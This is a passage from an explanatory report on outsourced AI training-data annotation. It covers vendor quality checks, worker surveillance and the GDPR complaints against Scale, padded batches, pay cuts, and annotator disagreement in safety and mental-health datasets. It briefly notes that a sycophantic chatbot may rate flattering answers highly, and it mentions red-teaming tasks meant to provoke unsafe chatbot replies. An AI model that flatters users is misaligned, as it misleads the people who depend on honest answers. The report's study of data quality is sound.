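The algorithm also assumes that each question has a true answer. If a criterion asks whether a letter is "suitably firm" and a third of the lawyers understand firmness differently, the algorithm counts their answers as errors. It then gives their answers less weight on every other criterion, including questions of law on which they may be excellent.

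### Layers of reviewers

Vendors can't check rubrics with gold items or combine them by voting, so they depend on reviewers. Under Mercor's *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, a reviewer or project lead gives specific feedback, the annotator corrects and resubmits the work, and someone reviews it again. If it's still not good enough, Mercor may take the annotator off the project, but it pays for honest hours even when the work is poor. At Outlier, many bad reviews can lead to permanent removal.

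A second reviewer helps most when the two find different errors. Suppose 40 of the 200 rubrics contain a serious mistake and each reviewer finds 70% of the mistakes they check for. The first reviewer leaves 12 faulty rubrics, and a second whose misses are unrelated to the first's would leave about four. But the 12 that the first reviewer missed are probably harder to spot. A second reviewer with the same training and checklist might find only 30% of them, leaving about eight.

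Mercor's list of common quality problems suggests what reviewers look for: incomplete or off-scope work, ignored instructions, broken links and files that don't run. A reviewer can find most of these without knowing the subject. But a legal rubric could have none of these problems and still state the wrong limitation period, so at least one reviewer needs to know the subject about as well as the writer does. Such reviewers are expensive, which is one reason for vendors to try AI systems as critics.

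### Copied and AI-written text

Vendors also restrict where annotators' work can come from. Handshake AI, the labelling business of the student job site Handshake, bans outside AI tools in its *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* and rejects questions taken from textbooks, study sites such as Chegg and Khan Academy, or an annotator's work for another vendor. The vendor Mindrift threatens annotators who submit AI-generated content without permission with account closure, cancelled payment and a permanent ban.

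These rules protect the value of the data as well as the vendor's reputation. A developer gains little by paying a lawyer for answers that its own model could have written. If many annotators use the same chatbot, their errors are no longer independent, so agreement measures and the Dawid-Skene algorithm will overestimate the quality of their work.

Enforcing the rules is harder. A program can compare a submission with web pages and earlier submissions, which catches verbatim copying but not a textbook question with new names and numbers. It can also record when somebody pastes text into the form. Outlier lists pasting when the project doesn't call for it among its common reasons for removing people from projects. The same list mentions auto-typers, programs that enter text one character at a time to imitate a person typing. An annotator can also avoid pasting by reading a chatbot's answer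 on a phone and typing it in.

Detectors that estimate whether a model wrote a text make mistakes, and a larger share of their flags are wrong when few people cheat. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written submissions and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. If 50 out of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, it flags 45 of those and 19 honest ones, so about three in ten flagged submissions are honest.

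That is a problem because vendors may stop paying people who are flagged, rather than just talk to them. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an Outlier worker in India described comparing pairs of AI answers for around three days. Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged breach of policy and, according to the worker, paid nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

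### Time and screen monitoring

Mercor pays its experts by the hour, so it also checks that they really work those hours. It requires them to run Insightful, a program that records working time and takes a few screenshots per hour while the timer is on. Reviewers look for long idle periods, unrelated activity, signs that somebody else is doing the work, and forbidden AI tools. Mercor says that a person always examines the evidence before it withholds pay, and that it emails the annotator the number of hours removed and the reason. The annotator can dispute the decision during the next pay period. Annotators who lose hours this way are unlikely to stay on the project.

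Screenshots are reasonable evidence of whether workers are cheating on their hours, but very weak evidence of whether a label is right. They can also mislead on long expert tasks, because a lawyer may look idle while reading a printed contract for 20 minutes, or look busy while typing continuously but carelessly.

Scale monitors Outlier annotators more closely on some projects. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale's August 2026 notice allows it to capture a screen image about once a minute and sometimes video. The images can include other tabs, notifications and information about third parties. Scale says it deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and that it may keep video for 90 days, subject to exceptions. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases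 after a single image. As written, Mercor's promise of human review before any loss of pay is a stronger protection.

Outlier workers told The Guardian that Scale constantly monitored them through Hubstaff, a program that could take screenshots of the websites they visited while working. A source at Scale said the company used Hubstaff to pay people accurately, not to "actively monitor" them.

### The complaints against Outlier

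*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) announces five complaints against Scale by the Vienna-based privacy group noyb, each on behalf of an individual worker, under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main establishment in the EU.

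The complaints have three parts. First, noyb alleges that trackers from companies including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook collect data while people work on Outlier. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, reports up to 19 trackers and the recording of keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group that worked with noyb, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Second, noyb objects to repeated identity checks through Persona that use documents and facial video. Third, it says that Scale did not answer workers who asked for their data.

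Scale told The Register that the complaints were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses Outlier's practices and requires contributors' consent. According to Popular AI, Scale told Reuters that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and make sure that it pays people correctly. It added that contributors switch on the screen recorder themselves and that it doesn't sell their personal data. No regulator had established any wrongdoing by early November.

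Some of the apparent contradictions arise because the claims are about different software. Scale says its screen monitor can't record keystrokes beyond what appears on the screen. That may well be true, but the allegation about keystrokes concerns trackers on the website.

Scale's defence fits the identity checks and the screen recorder fairly well, since there is a market for accounts and clients have secrets to protect. The defence is much harder to apply to the advertising trackers, which have little to do with quality control. A tracker from TikTok doesn't help anyone decide whether an annotator is honest or a label is right. Outlier's own privacy policy gives marketing as the reason for sharing data with social media and advertising networks, and the July 2024 version already did so.

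Scale's public reply relies on contributors' agreement, but its screen-monitoring notice says that the legal basis is "legitimate interests", not consent. The GDPR requires a company to weigh such interests against the rights of the person concerned. Contributors who refuse monitoring can stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid work on projects that require it. *Data Laws at Work*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that rights to transparency and consent protect workers poorly because the law treats them as free to choose, like consumers, although they are subordinate to the company that pays them.

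### The buyer's acceptance test

Finally, the developer decides whether to accept the batch. Reading all of it would mean paying for the work again, so developers check a sample. Large Chinese developers can usually inspect only 3% to 5% of a delivery, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), and some suppliers exploit this by polishing the first 5% and using a script to fill in the other 95%.

That trick depends on knowing which items the buyer will check. If the buyer checked a random 3% of the 100,000 items, about 2,850 of the 3,000 sampled would be junk. Random sampling works less well on a small order of expensive tasks. If 20 of our 200 contract tasks are seriously wrong, a random 5% sample (ten tasks) will miss all 20 about a third of the time.

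A sample also can't show whether the data will improve the model. Huxiu reports that buyers often judge a batch by eye or by trying it on a very small model, and that a batch one laboratory finds useful may be worthless to another. A more rigorous test is an ablation, which measures what something contributes by leaving it out. The developer trains two copies of the same model, one with the new batch and one without, and compares them on questions that neither has seen. Both copies should otherwise be trained in the same way and for the same amount.

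The result is noisy. On a test of 500 questions where both models score about 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. A batch that adds one point would appear to lower the score in 37% of such tests. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 4,800 questions. Comparing the two models question by question reduces the noise, since both usually get the same easy questions right, but two training runs can also differ by chance.

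Small expert orders are therefore difficult to test in this way. Huxiu estimates that it takes 10,000 to 100,000 high-quality items to visibly improve a model in one field. An order of 200 tasks, which includes about $68,000 of lawyers' time, may be excellent and still have no measurable effect. An ablation also measures only the average effect, so if 190 rubrics are good and ten reward the model for bad legal advice, the overall score may still rise.

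The result of an ablation depends on the buyer's model as well as the batch of data, since tasks that are too easy for a strong model can still help a weaker one. This could explain at least some of the disagreement between laboratories. Huxiu reports that some suppliers sell data from the same sources as public benchmarks, to raise a model's score on them. An ablation that used one of those benchmarks would make such data look better than it is, so the developer needs test questions that no supplier has seen.

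Chinese developers now run ablations on each supplier's data and permanently exclude suppliers whose data is poor, according to Huxiu. A supplier that expects this has a reason to maintain quality in the 95% of a batch that nobody will read. But ablation results are noisy, so a developer that blacklists suppliers after one disappointing result will also lose some good ones. People in the trade also told Huxiu that a data company's real advantage is knowing the staff who control the buyer's budget, which may weaken the threat of exclusion.

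## How outsourced annotation goes wrong in practice

Most public evidence about failed annotation comes from journalists, trade unions and annotators. They can often show that something went wrong and why, but they rarely see the finished labels, so they can't count how many were bad or how many reached a model. Vendors are better placed to count both but have little reason to publish the results.

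### Annotators who use AI to do the work

Vendors forbid annotators to use chatbots, but some do it anyway. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September that several contractors on OpenAI projects had been fired for this. One admitted it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

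When annotators use chatbots to do their work, the harm depends on the task. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes a project on which hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT. They summarise what the user wanted in each conversation, then rate and criticise several possible answers. If a contractor has ChatGPT write the summary, OpenAI receives any misreading of the user as though a person had confirmed it. The project also aims to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, and a chatbot that flatters people may well give flattering answers high ratings. Errors like these are systematic because many annotators use the same few chatbots.

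Cox's documents and interviews are good evidence that contractors do this and lose work for it, but they don't show what share of contractors do it. Counting dismissals wouldn't show that either, because reviewers go by unreliable signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

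In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used a language model for a simpler task, summarising the abstracts of medical papers. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Only 44 people took part, and the researchers had not told them to avoid language models.

A later experiment, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the rate of LLM use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking them not to use AI and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, while summaries from workers asked not to use AI left out more of the essential information. A buyer who looks only at the quality of each item could therefore prefer the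 work of people who cheat. These rates shouldn't be applied to lawyers or doctors, who do longer tasks and have much more pay to lose.

### Subcontractors and padded batches

A developer may pay enough for expert work without the money reaching an expert. Huxiu describes how an unnamed Beijing developer ordered 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions and answers at 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work to regional data centres at 30 yuan an item. The centres kept about half of that and passed the work to campus agents and organisers of part-time work at 12 to 15 yuan an item. The students who did the work in their dormitories got between 1.5 and 3 yuan an item.

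So at most 300,000 of the developer's 5 million yuan could have paid for labelling. To earn 20 yuan an hour, a student would have to finish an item every four and a half to nine minutes, hardly enough time to read a difficult legal question. Nobody follows a detailed annotation manual at that price, and the contractors padded everything except the part the buyer's inspectors would see.

Huxiu credits this account of a single order to another Chinese outlet, 硅星人. The account names no company, so none has had to respond to it. It shows how a chain of contractors can ruin an order, but not how often this happens.

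Long subcontracting chains also exist in the United States, though the evidence there is about working conditions, not padding. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found that GlobalLogic, a vendor to Google, hires some raters directly and others through at least seven staffing firms. The report suggests that this lets GlobalLogic make the firms bid against one another.

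Some suppliers sell model output in place of human annotation. According to Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher cited by Huxiu, most small data start-ups sell almost entirely model-generated data, which somebody may glance over before delivery. Others run large numbers of accounts on leading models, collect the step-by-step reasoning, tidy the format and sell it as advanced reasoning data. A developer that believes experts wrote this data may trust its labels on the very questions that models get wrong.

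### Spam and faked credentials

Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to supply Google with labels from specialists. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) relays a June 2025 investigation by Inc. magazine, which covered the programme from March 2023 to April 2024. Scale's internal documents described contributors submitting gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT. Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people were paid, that nobody checked whether they had the degrees the client required, and that some people Scale caught used a VPN to return. One former manager remembered receiving 800 spammers in a single allocation.

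Gibberish is probably the least harmful of these, since a reviewer can spot it at once. A fluent wrong answer from someone who falsely claims a chemistry degree is worse, because a reviewer without one may approve it, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat it.

Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The documents are strong evidence that spam was a serious problem inside the programme, but much weaker evidence about what Google received, because a company that removes spam will also write memos about it. The former manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down, which makes it hard to believe that Scale caught everything, although one manager sees only part of a large operation.

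In *Feeding the machine*, a late-2025 feature in The Verge, the heads of Mercor, Surge and Handshake all said that Scale had quality problems even before Meta invested in it. All three companies were competing for Scale's customers at the time, and Scale was suing Mercor, so their statements add little support to the claims of Scale's other critics.

Scale's records also suggest that it banned some workers by mistake. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider, Scale kept lists of workers it suspected of cheating or rated as low quality, and had marked others as "mistakenly banned". An estimate of spam based on the number of bans would have included these workers too.

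A few annotators do bad work on purpose. One contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox about either choosing between answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

One saboteur among 300 annotators would hardly reduce the value of the labels, but a larger group would. Suppose honest annotators are 85% accurate, so that by the formula given earlier each label is worth 0.49 of a clean one. If one annotator in ten starts clicking at random, average accuracy falls to 81.5% and a label is worth 0.40. If the same people instead use their skill to pick the answer they think is worse, accuracy falls to 78% and a label is worth 0.31. A single saboteur who writes rubrics could do much more harm than one who only labels.

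### Tasks outside the annotator's expertise

Honest, qualified annotators can still be given tasks outside their expertise. Google used to encourage raters of its Gemini models to skip specialised answers if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. Google told TechCrunch at the time that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly change its algorithms.

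That reply is reasonable for feedback about style, but it doesn't help when a single rating covers accuracy as well. A rater who knows no medicine can't tell whether the acidotic patient should get 150 or 780 milliequivalents of bicarbonate, but can see that both answers are polite and well organised and show their working. If the answer with the dangerous dose reads slightly better, the rater will choose it. Other raters without medical training will tend to make the same choice, so the error is systematic.

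AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 46% said they were given tasks without adequate training several times a week or more. The report also says that 87% regularly get such tasks, but that figure is less useful because it apparently includes everyone who did not answer "never". Even 46% may be too high for the industry as a whole, because the survey spread through social media and workers' networks, where people with complaints may be more likely to respond. AWU-CWA, as a union, also has an interest in the result.

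The interviews are more useful for understanding how the mismatch happens. One worker with a doctorate described a project that recruited biology specialists but gave them the same work as everyone else on all but one task. A former Outlier worker, an expert in business, had answers marked down by a reviewer who was not an expert in the field. The worker said managers preferred not to spend time on a proper appeal and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks. The wrong correction would then remain in the data, and the expert would learn to write what the reviewer expected.

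A harsher account, casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, alleges that Scale deliberately mismatched workers and tasks to justify low pay. It cites an Africa Uncensored investigation, which found that thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. The mismatch alone isn't enough evidence that Scale acted deliberately, because a vendor that had promised a client more specialists than it could find would produce the same pattern without planning to.

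### Deadlines, pay cuts and projects that stop

Many vendors set an average estimated time for each task. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet such times, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. One rater at Telus, another vendor to Google, said they had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. The rater said anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five.

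The rule can be harsher for people who try to make a model misbehave. A former Outlier worker had two hours to find a prompt that would "break" the AI and earned nothing if none worked. That gives a tired annotator a good reason to report a borderline answer as a failure. The developer may then not learn that a skilled person attacked its model for two hours without success, which would be useful to know.

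Annotators often don't know what standard they have to meet. Only 14% of respondents said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker said raters had to be 97% accurate, measured against instructions that didn't cover many of the answers they had to rate. Annotators in that position have to guess what the reviewer would say. One fact-checker guessed that bad instructions caused three-quarters of poor or unusable work. Bad instructions are a plausible cause, and a developer could fix them cheaply.

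Nearly every Mercor worker whom Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose, target times shrank and pay fell as a project went on. One retail expert had to write requests for business dashboards that the model couldn't fulfil. Her target time fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they couldn't answer, then had another chatbot make the result sound human. The developer was presumably paying for a person to find weaknesses that a model would miss.

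Another worker, Chris, dealt with the deadlines by working unpaid. He switched off the timer while he read the instructions and whenever he went over the target time. Even if his labels were excellent, the recorded times were shorter than the time he worked. If enough people do this, a manager who checks the records will conclude that the target is realistic and perhaps that it could be lower.

People across the industry gave Dzieza a similar explanation for these pressures. A developer finds a weakness in its model, orders a batch of data and pauses the work while it tests the effect. It then asks for something slightly different. The new tasks take longer than the vendor allowed for in its price, so the vendor cuts pay or tries to make annotators work faster. When the developer has enough data, or finds another vendor, the project ends. On this account, much of the chaos starts with developers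 who don't yet know what data they need, and vendors pass it on to annotators, who have the least power to object.

In November 2025 Mercor closed a project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It invited them to a new project, Nova, that paid $16. Workers told Dzieza that the job was exactly the same, except that it no longer had help channels or team leads to answer questions. A contractor quoted in VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* also said the tasks were nearly identical. Mercor called the claims "inaccurate", according to VnExpress. It told Dzieza that the work is project-based and contract, that it can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

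That may be a fair description of the contract, but the arrangement still harms the data. Between February and April 2026, vendors hired and dismissed Fowler, a screenwriter whose essay appears in Longreads (2026), on seven projects across four platforms. Each project has its own instructions, so a worker who keeps changing projects has to keep learning new ones. In response to the essay, Mercor said it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

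Security failures can also stop the work. Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after the March 2026 data breach, which shows how quickly a large buyer can leave when it no longer trusts a vendor with its plans. Mercor's revenue grew afterwards, so the breach apparently did little lasting damage to demand for its work. In 2025, Business Insider found that anyone with the link could open 85 of Scale's project documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google. Vendors can also go out of business. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November that Sama is liquidating its assets and blames lawsuits.

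### Why careless work can pay

Suppose a vendor pays $10 per task. A careful annotator needs half an hour and earns $20 an hour. A careless one finishes six tasks an hour and earns $60, minus the pay for any that reviewers reject. If they reject a share q of the careless work, the careless annotator earns

60(1 - q) dollars an hour

Careless work earns less than $20 an hour only if reviewers reject more than two-thirds of it. If they check just one task in five, they can reject at most a fifth, so careless work still earns at least $48 an hour.

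The threat of dismissal changes this calculation, but only by as much as the annotator expects to lose. It deters somebody who expects six months of well-paid work much more than somebody who expects the project to end next week. Vendors that end projects without warning therefore make their own rules harder to enforce.

Paying by the hour removes the incentive to rush but rewards working slowly. Vendors respond by setting target times and monitoring workers, which can make them rush again. The Telus rater who got five minutes' pay for any video, however long it took, was in effect paid per task.

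Bonuses for high scores from reviewers give annotators a reason to take care, but also to learn the reviewer's habits. If a reviewer likes long rubrics, or wrongly believes that a contract needs a certain clause, annotators who adapt will earn more than those who argue. Reviewers will then report that quality is rising. Losing access to work after low scores has the same effect, even without bonuses.

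Secrecy makes it harder to reward good work over the long term. One Mercor agreement that Dzieza saw let workers describe their job only in general terms, such as providing expertise to improve models for a top AI lab. An annotator who has written excellent rubrics for two years can't show them to the next vendor. Matthew McMullen, an executive with a decade in the industry, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives AI developers "pricing power", since people can't charge for experience they can't prove. It should also make good annotators harder for vendors to find. Developers could let annotators share their records with other vendors while still hiding what they are working on from rivals, which they have a legitimate reason to do.

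Buyers also struggle to tell good work from bad. People in the industry told The Verge that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. If checking a rubric takes 20 minutes, checking 100,000 would take more than 33,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 17 people. A vendor that spends more on careful work can't easily prove it, and may lose the order to one that spends less.

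Some buyers make little effort to get good labels. A purchasing manager quoted by Huxiu reasoned that large companies had already approved the money for data, and that buying more could hardly make the results worse. More data can make the results worse if the extra labels share a systematic error. Huxiu also reports that some suppliers privately promise shares or a cut of the profits to people who influence a developer's purchases, which may give those suppliers less reason to spend money on better labels.

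### Do better pay and conditions improve labels?

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that low pay and bad conditions lead to riskier AI systems. Edwin Chen, Surge's founder, told The Verge that the data he received in earlier jobs at Google, Twitter and Facebook was full of mistakes made by people with minimal pay and the wrong background. Both explanations are plausible, but the union and Surge have an interest in promoting them, because the union wants higher pay for the workers it represents and Surge sells more expensive labels.

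In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts varied the pay for small tasks on Mechanical Turk. People who were paid more did more work, but not better work. They also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than the others. But paying by quota produced better work for less money than paying an equivalent rate per piece.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for accurate work. The bonuses improved quality only on tasks where extra effort could produce a better result, and only if they were large enough for people to notice. By this reasoning, a bonus might persuade a lawyer to recheck a citation, but it can't help a rater with no medical knowledge judge a dose.

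Knowing what the labels are for can also affect annotators' work. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner hired about 2,500 people to label medical images. Those told that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers did more work than those given no explanation, but not significantly better work. Those told that their labels would be thrown away did worse work. Annotators on secret projects resemble the group given no explanation, so the experiment suggests that secrecy reduces the amount of work annotators do, but it doesn't show that secrecy lowers accuracy.

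All three experiments used short tasks for small sums, so they are a poor guide to a lawyer who spends ten hours on a rubric. They also provide little evidence about recruitment, where pay may matter most. A higher rate can attract better people, but Scale's experience suggests that it also attracts impostors. A pay cut may also do more harm than a rate that was low from the start. If people judge their pay against what they expect, as Mason and Watts found, $16 will feel worse to somebody who earned $21 last week than to somebody who has always earned $16.

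Mercor and Meta have the data to test this. Thousands of people did nearly the same task before and after the cut, so the companies could have experts check a random sample of labels from each project without knowing which project each label came from. They would need to analyse the people who stayed separately from those who joined later. Even then, they couldn't fully distinguish the effect of lower pay from that of losing team leads and help channels. A vendor could better separate these effects by giving randomly chosen teams on one project longer deadlines, higher pay or direct contact with the developer, and comparing their errors. Handshake has made a bigger change by employing about 800 experts full-time, according to Huxiu. It could test the effect by giving some of their tasks to its contractors as well.

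## Why careful annotators disagree, or share the same error

Honest, competent annotators with enough time still label the same item differently. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose answer A and 40 choose answer B. A reward model fitted to these choices will score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It will learn the same gap whether 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 are nearly indifferent and each picks A 60% of the time.

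A vendor can tell these two cases apart by asking the same annotators again a week later. People with firm preferences would nearly always repeat their choice, while indifferent people would repeat it only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time. A stable split can still have several causes, and the developer should respond differently to each. The two camps may differ in how they read the instructions, which users they imagined, or what they value.

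### Unclear instructions

In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which somebody tries to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers dropped 19 people for signs of careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 annotators per conversation. Each remaining annotator answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a "yes" to any of them counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

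The majority label differed from a safety expert's label in 34% of conversations. The expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. With 104 annotators, sampling error can explain only a little of this disagreement, so most of it would probably remain even with another hundred labels per conversation.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring each annotator's unwritten safety policy from their labels. A language model first marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. A program then finds a short list of rules that nearly reproduces one annotator's labels. One rule might be that a conversation is unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject.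 Rules that fit an annotator's labels but not the experts' labels suggest why the annotator and the experts disagree.

In the DICES data, some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's last reply. The mistake is understandable, since Aroyo and colleagues describe several of the questions as about "the conversation". Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not settle either case. More labels would only show how many people read the policy each way. A practice item with feedback should correct the first mistake, and the developer can fix the other two problems by deciding what it wants and adding that to the policy.

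Oesterling and colleagues tested the accuracy of their method mainly on five language models. Pairs of these AI annotators disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers in one safety dataset, and the researchers expect people to disagree more. The rules and a similar method based on weighted concepts reproduced between 71% and 83% of each model's labels. Copying another model's labels would have been right for 80% to 90% of the answers in that dataset, so the rules only roughly describe what an annotator does. The two methods matched about 90% of the human labels supplied with that dataset and about 76% of those in another, but neither figure shows how well they capture one person's policy. The advantage of the rules is that a person can read them. They also revealed a difference the researchers had planted by telling one AI annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe.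 A developer could treat each rule as a guess and check it with the annotators concerned.

### Values and backgrounds

Annotators who understand a policy the same way may still disagree about what is harmful. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm), using their own values. An AI model wrote the prompts, and the researchers selected mostly borderline ones. People who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while those who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones.

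These differences were small. Annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Still, a developer that trained a separate reward model for each demographic group would probably capture only a small part of the disagreement. Predictions improved when they adapted safety models to individual annotators. This could help a product that learns from each user's feedback, but one annotator's values poorly predict what a stranger wants.

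Some differences between groups may come from the task itself. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine annotators agreed with one another more than other groups did on one measure, while White annotators did so on two others. But they say they can't yet separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poor task design.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted their rules to the majority label within each group of DICES annotators. In one conversation, the user claims that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later speaks warmly about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The groups may differ in values, or they may have interpreted the policy differently, since it didn't cover changing the subject. A developer could find out which by giving both groups a clearer policy with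 worked examples. If both groups then apply it in the same way but one still objects to it, they differ in values. Their labels would then agree only because the developer had written one group's view into the policy.

### Three psychiatrists

Professional training doesn't remove such differences. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented messages about mental health. After practising with the rubric together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including correctness, empathy, potential harm and "boundaries" (how clearly the answer set out the limits of an AI).

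Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Agreement below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, because a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances. A and C also judged boundaries differently. C gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, and gave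 an average of 3.8.

More psychiatrists would make the average more stable. If others differ in the way these three did, the standard formula for averaged ratings implies that using 32 of them would raise the reliability of the boundaries score to 0.75, which is excellent under the same guideline. But averaging A's and C's standards, however precisely, still produces a standard that neither of them uses.

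Better instructions might help more than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They argue that further training can't resolve a conflict between clinical philosophies and might only make the psychiatrists conform. That seems right about whether an AI must always identify itself. But whether it identifies itself in a particular answer is a matter of fact, and a rubric could ask about that separately. The psychiatrists would then probably agree on the label, and the developer would have to decide how much it should count.

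Some of the disagreement may also matter less in training than these figures imply. The intraclass correlation Jafari and colleagues used is lowered when one psychiatrist scores every answer a point lower than the others do, but that psychiatrist would make the same choices as them in a preference comparison.

The psychiatrists also had to guess who had written each message. Expert B said the same answer could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Collecting more labels can't provide the missing information about the patient. Researchers could test for this ambiguity by adding an age and a medical history to the message and seeing whether the scores converge. If they do, the best answer to the original message may be to ask the user a question before giving advice.

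The evidence for three coherent schools of thought is weaker than the interviews suggest. Jafari and colleagues cite C's scores for potential harm, which were the highest, as part of their evidence that C's outlook was consistent. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean C saw the least harm. They report the most disagreement on suicide and self-harm, although their figures show slightly more on hallucinations. The average deviation was about 0.60 points for both, compared with 0.46 for ADHD, so the difference is modest.

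With only three experts, each scoring every answer once, we can't tell whether their disagreements came from their professional schools or from individual habits or inconsistency. A better test would be to recruit several psychiatrists from each school and have them state their approach before scoring. If psychiatrists from the same school agreed much more with one another than with the rest, a developer would have good reason to model the schools separately.

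### No settled preference

Sometimes an annotator has no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a widespread problem in the data behind chatbots. They draw on Philip Converse's survey research from the 1960s, which found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were often only weakly related. People may answer just to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

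Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models, mostly about their own values or controversial subjects. The participants rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and had no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

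Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that compares the meaning of texts to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Rate for the median annotator | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 |

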